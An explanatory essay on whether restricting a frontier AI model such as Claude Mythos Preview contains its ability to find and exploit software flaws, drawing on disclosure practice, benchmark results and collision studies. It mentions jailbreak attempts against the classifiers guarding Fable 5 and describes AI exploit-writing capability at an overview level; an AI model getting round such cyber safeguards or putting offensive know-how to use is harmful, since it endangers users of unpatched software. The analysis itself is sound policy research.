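# Whether withholding a frontier AI model contains capabilities that weaker models can rediscover

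## What withholding a model could contain

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. Finding vulnerabilities was long a job for human specialists, but AI models can now do much of it, and some developers keep their strongest models from the public for that reason. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders more time to harden their systems, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Under this kind of restriction, only selected partners or vetted users can run a model or use its most dangerous abilities. But software makers repair the vulnerabilities the model finds and announce the repairs, and attackers can read the announcements too. How much a restriction contains therefore depends on how much an outsider with a weaker model can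 rebuild from those announcements.

### From a flaw to a public record

An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A product can have a vulnerability for years without anyone creating an exploit for it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know of it. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, lists three rival meanings in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*: a flaw unknown to both maker and public, a flaw that becomes public before the maker hears of it, and a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a fix, but is still open on machines that nobody has updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to the public and users having it installed. During that time,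 an n-day can do as much damage to a user without the fix as a zero-day can.

Most professional finders practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker first and keep the details secret, under embargo, until a fix is ready or a deadline passes, usually after 90 days. An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes it as a courtesy to the maker that no longer matters once details appear in public or attacks begin. An embargo can also fail because of a collision, in which two parties independently find the same vulnerability. When a second report arrives, CERT/CC advises the maker to reconsider the embargo, since the flaw is apparently easy to find. It also advises checking that the second report is independent, because researchers talk to each other, and even a casual remark about interesting findings in a product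 can prompt others to search it for vulnerabilities.

A software maker could in principle fix a flaw without announcing it, but installing updates takes effort, and people put it off unless they have a reason to act. Knowing that a vulnerability exists often prompts them to update, according to CERT/CC, and far fewer people install a silent fix than a clearly described one. But attackers can also learn about the flaw from the notice that protects users.

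Much of this information ends up in a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record, an entry in a shared catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require each record to include at least one affected product, the type of vulnerability, a description and a link to a public source. The record should also identify components, features or even functions where needed to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. A record that follows the rules therefore shows readers where to look for the flaw, sometimes precisely.

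### Who can run what

A model searching for software flaws usually works in a harness, the software that picks targets, gives the model tools, repeats attempts and checks results. Aspen Digital explains that without a harness, a model can answer questions but cannot reliably run code, open files or remember its earlier work. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes how security companies build harnesses that combine several models to find bugs, write proofs that the bugs are real and analyse malware. A developer that withholds a model cannot control what others achieve with weaker models in their own harnesses.

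*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, divides access to AI systems into four tiers. In the narrowest tier, only the organisation that built a system can use it. The second tier adds selected partners and customers who must go through a sales contact. The third tier is public, meaning anyone can sign up. The widest tier is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The survey assigns a tier to the model and harness together, so a private harness built on a public model does not count as public.

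The last of these steps, releasing the weights, differs in kind from the others because it is permanent, whereas a developer can easily lift a mistaken restriction. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off an account or withdraw the model altogether, but it can do none of this with downloaded weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models, including that the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that after discovering a dangerous ability, a developer can patch or retire a system it controls, but not a population of independent copies.

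### Four things that might stay inside

When people talk about containing a model's "capability", they may mean any of four things: knowledge of one particular flaw, knowledge of a kind of flaw, the ability to find flaws unaided, or the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

Waybill is an invented program that shipping companies use to track parcels. A restricted model reads through Waybill's code without being told where to look and finds that the part that reads scanned labels uses a length written on the label without checking it. The maker releases a fix. A CVE record then lists Waybill, the affected versions, the label reader and the type of mistake. A stranger with a much weaker model reads the record.

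This flaw is now public. Anyone running an old version of Waybill is exposed until they update, and restricting the model does not protect them.

The record also reveals something about the kind of flaw, so the stranger can look for the same unchecked length in Waybill's invoice reader or in a competitor's product. A flaw found that way is a variant, meaning a different vulnerability with the same root cause or pattern as a known one, or one left by an incomplete fix. How much the stranger learns from the record depends on how new the pattern is. Unchecked lengths are well known, so here the stranger mostly learns where to look for them. If the restricted model had found a pattern that no one had described before, a single write-up could have enabled people to search a whole class of software for it.

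The ability to find flaws unaided has not leaked at all. Suppose Waybill's login code contains a different mistake, in the rules for who may reset whose password, and nobody has announced it. The record on the label reader doesn't help a model find it. The model has to decide where to look in a large body of code and rule out many harmless oddities. Lbath and colleagues reserve the word "discover" for this, and count a result only when nobody pointed the system to a candidate.

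The record does not contain an exploit either. Lbath and colleagues treat proof as a separate task, which they call "validate". The system takes a candidate flaw from any source, confirms or rejects it, and demonstrates it if it is real. The demonstration may be a full exploit or just an input that shows the flaw is there, and a system that can produce such an input may still fail to produce an exploit. A model that is poor at searching for flaws might also do well at validating one that someone else has found.

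However, the stranger's model may have been able to do all of this from the start and lacked only the location. If so, the restriction withheld no skill, only the location, which the record made public.

### The argument from rediscovery

The case against restriction has three premises: a restricted model's findings become public, others can learn from them where to look, and with that information a weaker model can rediscover the vulnerabilities. If all three hold, restriction contains little. Rediscovery means finding a vulnerability that someone else, or a stronger model, had already found, with or without hints.

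Of these, the premise that findings become public seems likely to hold in the long run, because developers who want flaws repaired need makers to ship fixes and users to install them. It is less certain in the short run, when many findings may still be under embargo, though some information leaks even then. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* gives mundane examples, such as an email copied to the wrong person, or a post announcing that someone has found a flaw in a product, with no other details.

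Practitioners give good support to the idea that such small hints are enough. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease" because, in the centre's experience, a skilled person who knows only that a feature contains a vulnerability can find it. But this advice assumes that the reader has the skill to use the hint, and the dispute is over whether a weaker model has that skill.

So the argument depends mostly on the claim that "a weaker model can do the rest", and "the rest" could mean recognising the mistake once someone has shown the model the right function, finding variants, or building an exploit. Recognition is also easy to overrate. A model that calls every function dangerous will "rediscover" every flaw anyone shows it, but would be useless for an actual search. A fair test has to include code without the flaw, ideally the repaired version of the same function.

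A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on the pointer. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the advantage lies in the security expertise that engineers build into a harness ("the moat is the system, not the model"), so others can reach similar results with models that are already available. Fort founded AISLE, a security company that uses such a harness, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. SANS, which trains security professionals, likewise argues that earlier models could already do these things with a good harness and perhaps a few more attempts, and that newer models mainly reduce the engineering required. On this view, restricting a model withholds only convenience, which may still matter because many would-be attackers can't do the engineering.

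### The reply, and what a delay is worth

Defenders of restriction can accept that findings leak and still argue that withholding a model contains the skill of making them. Being pointed to one flaw does not teach an attacker to find the next. The software's maker has also usually released a fix by the time the flaw is made public, so the information becomes less useful to attackers as users update. An attacker who can find flaws unaided has a supply of zero-days, for which no update exists yet.

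They can also grant that weaker models will eventually catch up. Permanent containment would mean that no outsider ever acquires the ability by another route, while delay requires only that outsiders acquire it later than they otherwise would and that somebody uses the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues for delay with a game-theoretic model in which defenders' welfare depends on the gap between their AI capability and the attackers', not on the absolute level of either. Giving both sides the same AI model at the same moment speeds the attacker up more, because a defender has to build and test a patch while an attacker only has to make an exploit work. The paper therefore recommends letting defenders have the model first rather than withholding it entirely.

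Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a restriction slows only those who lack a substitute. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. The volunteers who maintain a small open-source project often have none of these options. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, the restriction shifts the balance of access in the attackers' favour. But opportunistic attackers usually have few substitutes or none, so a restriction delays them most. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because that depends on how much harm each group would do.

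The same paper gives an exact condition for a useful head start. Selected defenders receive the model at time zero and finish deploying protection at time $T_P$. Attackers acquire a substitute at time $T_S$, and the developer releases the model to everyone at time $\tau$. The head start counts only if $T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$. When deployment happens at a constant rate $\mu$ per year and substitution at a constant rate $\lambda$, independently of each other, the probability of that is

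$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Commey's baseline sets $\lambda$ at 0.95, which means attackers need a little over a year on average. This value is assumed, not measured. If defenders take six months on average ($\mu = 2$) and public release also comes after six months, the head start succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. Postponing the release forever raises the figure only to 68 per cent, because attackers keep finding substitutes in the meantime. Faster repair helps more with these inputs. Halving the defenders' average to three months, while still releasing after six, raises the figure from 52 to 74 per cent.

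The formula assumes that the attackers' rate stays the same whatever the defenders do. People who expect rediscovery would disagree, because each fix that defenders publish shows attackers where to find a flaw. Commey's definition of a substitute suggests a partial answer to this objection. A substitute must be adequate for a specified ability, so a published fix can reveal one flaw without bringing attackers closer to a substitute for the model's ability to search for flaws.

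### Evidence that could settle it

Tests can show whether a weaker model misses a flaw because it doesn't know where to look or because it lacks the skill to recognize it, provided the testers record the hint level, which is how much they tell the model about the flaw's location: nothing, the project, the file, the function or the patch. If the model succeeds when given the function but fails when given only the project, the restriction was still holding back the ability to search. If it does about as well with no hint, and without many false alarms, the restriction was holding back little. Exploits need separate tests, because a model that can spot a flaw may not be able to exploit it.

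Collisions, in which independent finders report a flaw that a restricted model also found, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. If the finders report the flaw before anyone has published a hint, withholding the model did not contain even that particular flaw. A cluster of reports after an announcement is weaker evidence, because the announcement may have led everyone to look in the same place.

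It takes time to tell whether withholding a model contains an ability permanently or only delays its spread. The quantity to watch is the capability lag, the time between a restricted or closed model reaching a level of ability and a more widely available model reaching it. A single open-weight model that matches the restricted model at unaided search would show that containment of that ability was not permanent. Years without such a model would make permanent containment more plausible but would not prove it.

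The value of the delay depends on how many of the flaws software makers fix during it, how many users install the fixes, and whether attackers exploit the flaws first. A four-month delay in which most users update is worth more than a year in which nobody reads the reports.

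## Claude Mythos Preview: what was withheld and what was published

Much of the dispute about restricting models concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote at length about what the model had found, so outsiders could learn a lot without access to it.

### From restriction to partial release

A data leak revealed the model's existence in March 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic officially announced the model, said it did not plan to make it generally available, and started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations the model for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to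 $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and some other risky subjects and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has no such safeguards for cybersecurity. From then on Anthropic was withholding certain kinds of answers rather than a model, and the restriction depended on how well the classifiers worked. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked requests) in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

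On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named China and Russia as countries whose military intelligence might use the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned officials about jailbreaks.

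Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the jailbreak turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It says other public models could find them too, without a jailbreak. Anthropic, which had itself restricted Mythos Preview, was therefore arguing that withholding its model would not contain the ability to find flaws, at least easy ones. Outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the demonstration.

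On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew all the controls the following week. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for future models. The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply has probably not received controlled technology, because they never see the model itself.

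Anthropic then widened access for defenders. It announced in August that the model was available in a security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

### What outsiders could read

By the April announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore described a handful of them in detail and the rest only in outline.

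| Finding | What Carlini and colleagues published | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system: a 27-year-old flaw | Full explanation | Place and kind |
| FFmpeg, a video library: a 16-year-old flaw | Full explanation | Place and kind |
| FreeBSD, an operating system: a 17-year-old flaw | Full explanation, including how the exploit works | Place, kind and much of the exploit |
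| Linux kernel: several new flaws | General account, a pointer to one recent fix, hashes | One place, otherwise kinds |
| Every major web browser | A general exploitation technique, hashes | That flaws exist |
| An unnamed program for running virtual machines | The type of mistake, a hash | Kind, and a hint at the place |
| Cryptography libraries | The protocols affected, hashes | Kind and general area |

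The fully explained flaws became the obvious test cases for weaker models, because anyone could now show a model the function that contained the flaw. Most of the flaws were of familiar kinds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. The write-ups therefore revealed more about where the flaws were than about what kinds of flaw to look for.

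Patches and advisories kept revealing where more flaws were. Patches are the most exact pointers, since they show which lines the maker changed, but some advisories from Anthropic's programme also name the file and line in their titles. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings, launched on 22 May according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026). Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maker, the entry shows only a date and a hash. After the report, it also shows the flaw's status and severity. The project and the type of mistake appear only when the disclosure window closes. Until then, an attacker can learn from the entry that somebody has found a serious flaw in some open-source project, but that doesn't help in finding it. Some fixes predate Anthropic's report, as VulnCheck noticed,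 perhaps because someone else had found the flaw independently.

The hashes reveal the least. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string or find another document that produces the same one. Anthropic can therefore publish a report's hash immediately and the report after disclosure, and anyone can check that the two match. It promised to publish the reports for the findings in the April post within 135 days of telling the maker. Carlini and colleagues admit that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a report, which could be blank. The labels reveal slightly more, for instance that one hash stands for a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen.

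Outsiders could also read how the search worked. Many copies of the model each took a different part of a program, read the code, ran it to test for suspected flaws and wrote reports. Another copy then screened out the trivial reports. This description doesn't reveal where any flaw is or what kind it is. It does show that the harness was simple, which counts against the view that the expertise lies mostly in the harness. Others can easily copy a simple harness, but their results will depend on the model they run in it.

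Carlini and colleagues report that the search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, while the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Someone who already knew where to look might have paid something like the smaller sum. The real saving is less than this 400-fold difference suggests, because the other runs produced several dozen other findings and a second run aimed at the right place might have failed.

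### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon. This reasoning supports only a delay in release. Carlini and colleagues think that attackers could gain in the short run if developers release such models carelessly, but that AI will favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did.

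*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits "one of our primary motivations" for restricting the model. Anthropic had earlier tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced a working exploit 181 times, although the test left out the sandbox that normally confines a web page. In another test, Mythos Preview picked 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40.

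The same document makes a much weaker case that Mythos Preview was needed to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked". They advise companies without access to Mythos Preview to start searching with public models, and expect those companies to find many hundreds of flaws.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model still could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

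### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed exploiting vulnerabilities separately from finding them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

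Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had concluded that the two models were equally capable. Several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Many older benchmarks also could not distinguish between strong models because scores were already close to the maximum.

Epoch AI had no benchmark hard enough to measure the model's ability to find flaws, so it counted published vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 large organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The model may not explain the whole increase, because Anthropic had also just handed out its usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for that much searching.

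Curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the earlier tools. One project isn't conclusive, and curl may have had few flaws left to find. But an Anthropic test that Epoch AI cites also suggests a modest gain. Models had to find flaws in open-source programs, and the lowest level of credit was for causing a crash. Mythos Preview reached at least that level 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for the public Opus 4.8.

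Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them is unclear. It suspects that this advantage was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both matter to defenders with limited staff, because people have to check every report. The evidence on false alarms is thin. Cloudflare, one of the companies that used the model, praised its low rate of false alarms, and so did curl's maintainers, even though four of the five reports on curl were wrong.

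### Cost and marketing as explanations

Anthropic might have withheld the model because it was expensive to run. Partners who used up their credits were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), about five times the price of Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes the advance largely to a renewed ability to build bigger models, which generally cost more to run. Even in June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and made its return to them depend on capacity.

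Cost may well have contributed to the decision in April, but it cannot explain why Mythos 5 stayed restricted in June. Fable 5, which is the same model at the same price, was on general sale by then. The two differed in their cyber safeguards, as one would expect if Anthropic's stated reason was the real one.

Marketing is harder to rule out, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its maker. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who says the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. Nolan notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing about a week before it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly Anthropic released a public version of a model deemed too disruptive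 for the public. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who had presented an alarmed video about the model, put himself at "50/50" on that question.

The sceptics were right that outsiders could check little in April. Since then, the British institute's tests and newer exploitation benchmarks have supported the central claim, and Epoch AI rejects the idea that the claim was only hype. Anthropic said at the start that releasing models of this class would depend on better safeguards, and the quick release is consistent with that. A commercial motive could have shaped the publicity, but that would not make the exploits less real.

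### If the gain lay mainly in exploitation

Two of the exploitation benchmarks tell the model exactly where the flaw is, so they come close to directly testing how much that information helps a model exploit it. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 fixed flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model receives the vulnerable program and the patch, which is the highest hint level. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the standard harness, though one did so twice in a private harness. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives the model a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times.

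An advisory could hardly give an outsider more information than these models already had, and most of the models still failed. If the gain was mainly in exploitation, pointing to a flaw gives away the smaller part of it. Restricting the model would also give some protection to people who have not yet installed a fix, because an attacker who reads the patch still has to build the exploit without the best tool for it.

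That protection is weaker against attackers who can write exploits themselves. Carlini and colleagues report that a security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, which Mythos Preview had not needed. Some flaws also take little skill to exploit, such as a login check that anyone can skip, and for those an attacker mainly needs to know where the flaw is. Anthropic also did not expect its lead in exploitation to last. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months.

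## Secret zero-days and bug reports: how often two people find the same flaw

A collision, where two parties independently find the same flaw, can expose a restricted model's finding even if nobody publishes a hint. In 2014 a Google researcher and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, within days of each other. The flaw had been in the code for years, as Herr, Schneier and Morris recount in *Taking Stock* (2017). That year, they and a team at RAND, an American research organisation, both tried to measure how often collisions happen. They studied flaws found by people, often using automated testing tools, so the results show how common collisions were before AI models could search for flaws.

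Both teams were responding to a dispute over intelligence agencies' practice of keeping some zero-days secret so that they can use them for spying. This leaves everyone who runs the software exposed if a criminal or a rival agency finds the same flaw. If that rarely happens, the secrecy does the public little harm.

### A private stock of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. The exploits came from a private research group with the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat its exploits as a stand-in for a state's arsenal.

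By March 2016, 40 per cent of the exploits had become public, or 36 per cent without the eight that BUSBY itself gave away. Anyone keeping such a stock would regularly discard exploits that had become public, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share lost between checks. The median loss was 5.76 per cent with yearly checks and 0.87 per cent with checks every 90 days. The 90-day figure is less than a quarter of the yearly one because little or nothing became public in many 90-day periods. The yearly losses varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

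Exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found the flaw, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average with a statistical model because many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended. Neither the type of flaw nor whether the source code was public made a statistically significant difference to how long an exploit lasted, but with only 127 exploits in this part of the analysis, they could have missed a real difference.

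The two headline results do not fit together well. At a steady loss of 5.76 per cent a year, exploits would last about 17 years on average, not 6.9. The results differ because the two calculations include different exploits. The yearly loss is a share of the whole stock, including exploits whose status BUSBY was unsure of and ones whose flaw disappeared when the maker rewrote the code. The estimate of average life leaves these out and follows each remaining exploit from the day BUSBY found the flaw.

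By this method, 26 of the 127 exploits (about 21 per cent) became public through someone else in their first year. In each of the next five years, outsiders found between 8 and 12 per cent of those still secret. Ablon and Bogart consider the risk roughly constant over time, given the wide margins of error, but they also note that collisions often came within the first year. For newly found flaws, 21 per cent is probably a better guide than 5.76 per cent.

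BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. It finished 71 per cent of its exploits within a month, but the slowest took 955 days. These times cover only successful attempts and depend on the kind of flaw. The security company Risk Based Security points out that 500 simple website flaws would give a median of one day (RBS 2017). Still, BUSBY's times suggest that a skilled team that rediscovers a flaw could have a working exploit within weeks. A model that writes exploits in hours would save such a team about three weeks per flaw, which is little compared with the years the flaw may stay secret.

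### Duplicate reports to software makers

Herr, Schneier and Morris, researchers at Harvard, used software makers' records of reported flaws. They counted a collision when two different parties had reported the same flaw. Their final dataset covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. Of these, 340 (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records were poor. They list only one finder for Heartbleed, so the best-known collision is missing from the data.

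Herr and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of duplicate reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report. For Android, "a month" is approximate, because the dates were sorted only by calendar month and the paper's first version gave the same share for 60 days. About a fifth of the Chrome flaws with duplicates, and about 30 per cent of those in Firefox and Android, had more than two finders. One flaw had 11 duplicate reports.

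The estimate changed twice in 2017, mainly because of Chrome.

| Version | Chrome flaws | Chrome flaws with duplicates | Chrome rate | Rate for all software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, July | 3,397 | 468 | 13.8% | 15–20% within a year |
| Conference slides, summer | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| Revised version, October | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% | 12.7% |

In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues also combined their rediscovery rate with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) was keeping secret. They concluded that rediscovery of those flaws by others might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

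A critical blog post, *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), then examined the 468 Chrome duplicates and found that most came from Google's own automated testing system, which had reported the same crash more than once. The blogger thought perhaps 45 were real collisions, or 1.3 per cent of the Chrome flaws. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier admitted that they had mistakenly relied on the database's "duplicate" label, which also covered repeat reports from one person. They also withdrew the claim about the NSA, since nobody outside the agencies knows what kinds of flaw they keep.

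They then checked the Chrome records by hand and kept only flaws in the version that ordinary users run. A first pass produced the rates on the slides Herr, Ablon and colleagues prepared for the Black Hat security conference. The Chrome rate rose again in October, perhaps because more records were accessible by then. The Firefox rate fell from 17.1 to 14.0 per cent after a similar check, and the Android figures stayed the same.

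The October version still counts a collision when Google's testing system and an outsider find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues defend this by arguing that attackers can run automated tools too, and that a widely available tool makes collisions more likely. The same reasoning applies to AI models. If two parties use similar models to search the same program and find the same flaw, both have it, even if the search took little skill.

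### Why the two figures differ

RAND's 5.7 per cent is a yearly rate for a private stock of flaws, while Harvard's 12.7 per cent is the share of all reported flaws that ever received a duplicate report. Harvard set no fixed time limit, but in practice the time was short, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out. The gap is therefore wider than the difference between 5.7 and 12.7 per cent. After three months, 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws had a duplicate, compared with RAND's 0.87 per cent for 90 days. Herr and colleagues call the gap "striking" even after allowing for the different questions. But RAND's figure for the first year after discovery, 21 per cent, is close to the Android rate, so some of the disagreement comes from how RAND calculated its 5.7 per cent.

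The finders differed as well. Chrome, Firefox and Android attract many people who search the same code with similar tools, often for a reward. Risk Based Security expects more duplicates in reward programmes for this reason, and because the flaws reported there tend to be easier to find. This fits figures that the reward company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, in which 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next tier down. BUSBY's researchers, by contrast, were looking for flaws worth turning into exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such teams look for different flaws from public researchers and use different techniques. Fuzzing, for example, which feeds a program large amounts of junk input until it crashes, often turns up different flaws from those people find by reading the code.

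Neither study measures how often attackers find a flaw that somebody is keeping secret. In CyberScoop's *Study*, Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected that Harvard had confused the flaws that bug bounty hunters find with those an adversary can find. He said that comparing American, Chinese and Russian stockpiles of flaws would require a security clearance from all three countries. RAND has the same problem, because it could detect a collision only when the second finder made the flaw public. If a foreign agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted it as still secret. But their rate could also overstate the risk that an adversary finds a secret flaw, because rival agencies have different needs and may search in very different places, as Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

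Some apparent collisions may also have started from a public hint. Herr and colleagues could not tell how many of their duplicates began that way. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that a disclosure sets off a rush like children's football, where "one person runs towards the ball and everyone follows".

Harvard's study is easier to check than RAND's because most of its data is public, which is how the blogger found the mistake. Only RAND and BUSBY can check RAND's data. BUSBY also held back 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive. If those were still in use, they were probably still secret, and including them would have lowered RAND's collision rate.

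### Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful

Part of what decides how often finders collide is how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, all equally easy to find, and two people search it independently. If one finds $a$ flaws and the other finds $b$, the expected number they share is

$$\frac{a\,b}{N}$$

If the second person found $b$ of a program's $N$ flaws, each flaw the first person found has a $b/N$ chance of being among them. Two people who each find 100 flaws will share about 10 if the program has 1,000 flaws, and about one if it has 10,000.

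Real flaws are not equally easy to find. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the first person finds flaw $i$ and $q_i$ the chance that the second does. The expected overlap is then

$$\sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{a\,b}{N} + N\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now the numbers each person can expect to find. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$, is positive when both tend to find the same flaws and negative when each is good at finding what the other misses.

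Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws are easy, and that each person has a 55 per cent chance of finding any easy flaw and a 5 per cent chance of finding any hard one. Each still finds about 100 flaws, but they now share about 32 instead of 10, nearly all of them easy. Now suppose the program has 10,000 flaws, of which the same 100 are easy, and each person again finds about 55 easy flaws and 45 hard ones. They still share about 30, even though the program has ten times as many flaws.

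A collision rate alone therefore doesn't show whether flaws are sparse or plentiful, because finders may collide often by picking the same easy flaws, or rarely by searching in different places. Ablon and Bogart take their low rate to mean that flaws are plentiful, very hard to find, or both. BUSBY lost 21 per cent of its exploits in the first year and only about half that share in later years, possibly because others found the easy flaws first.

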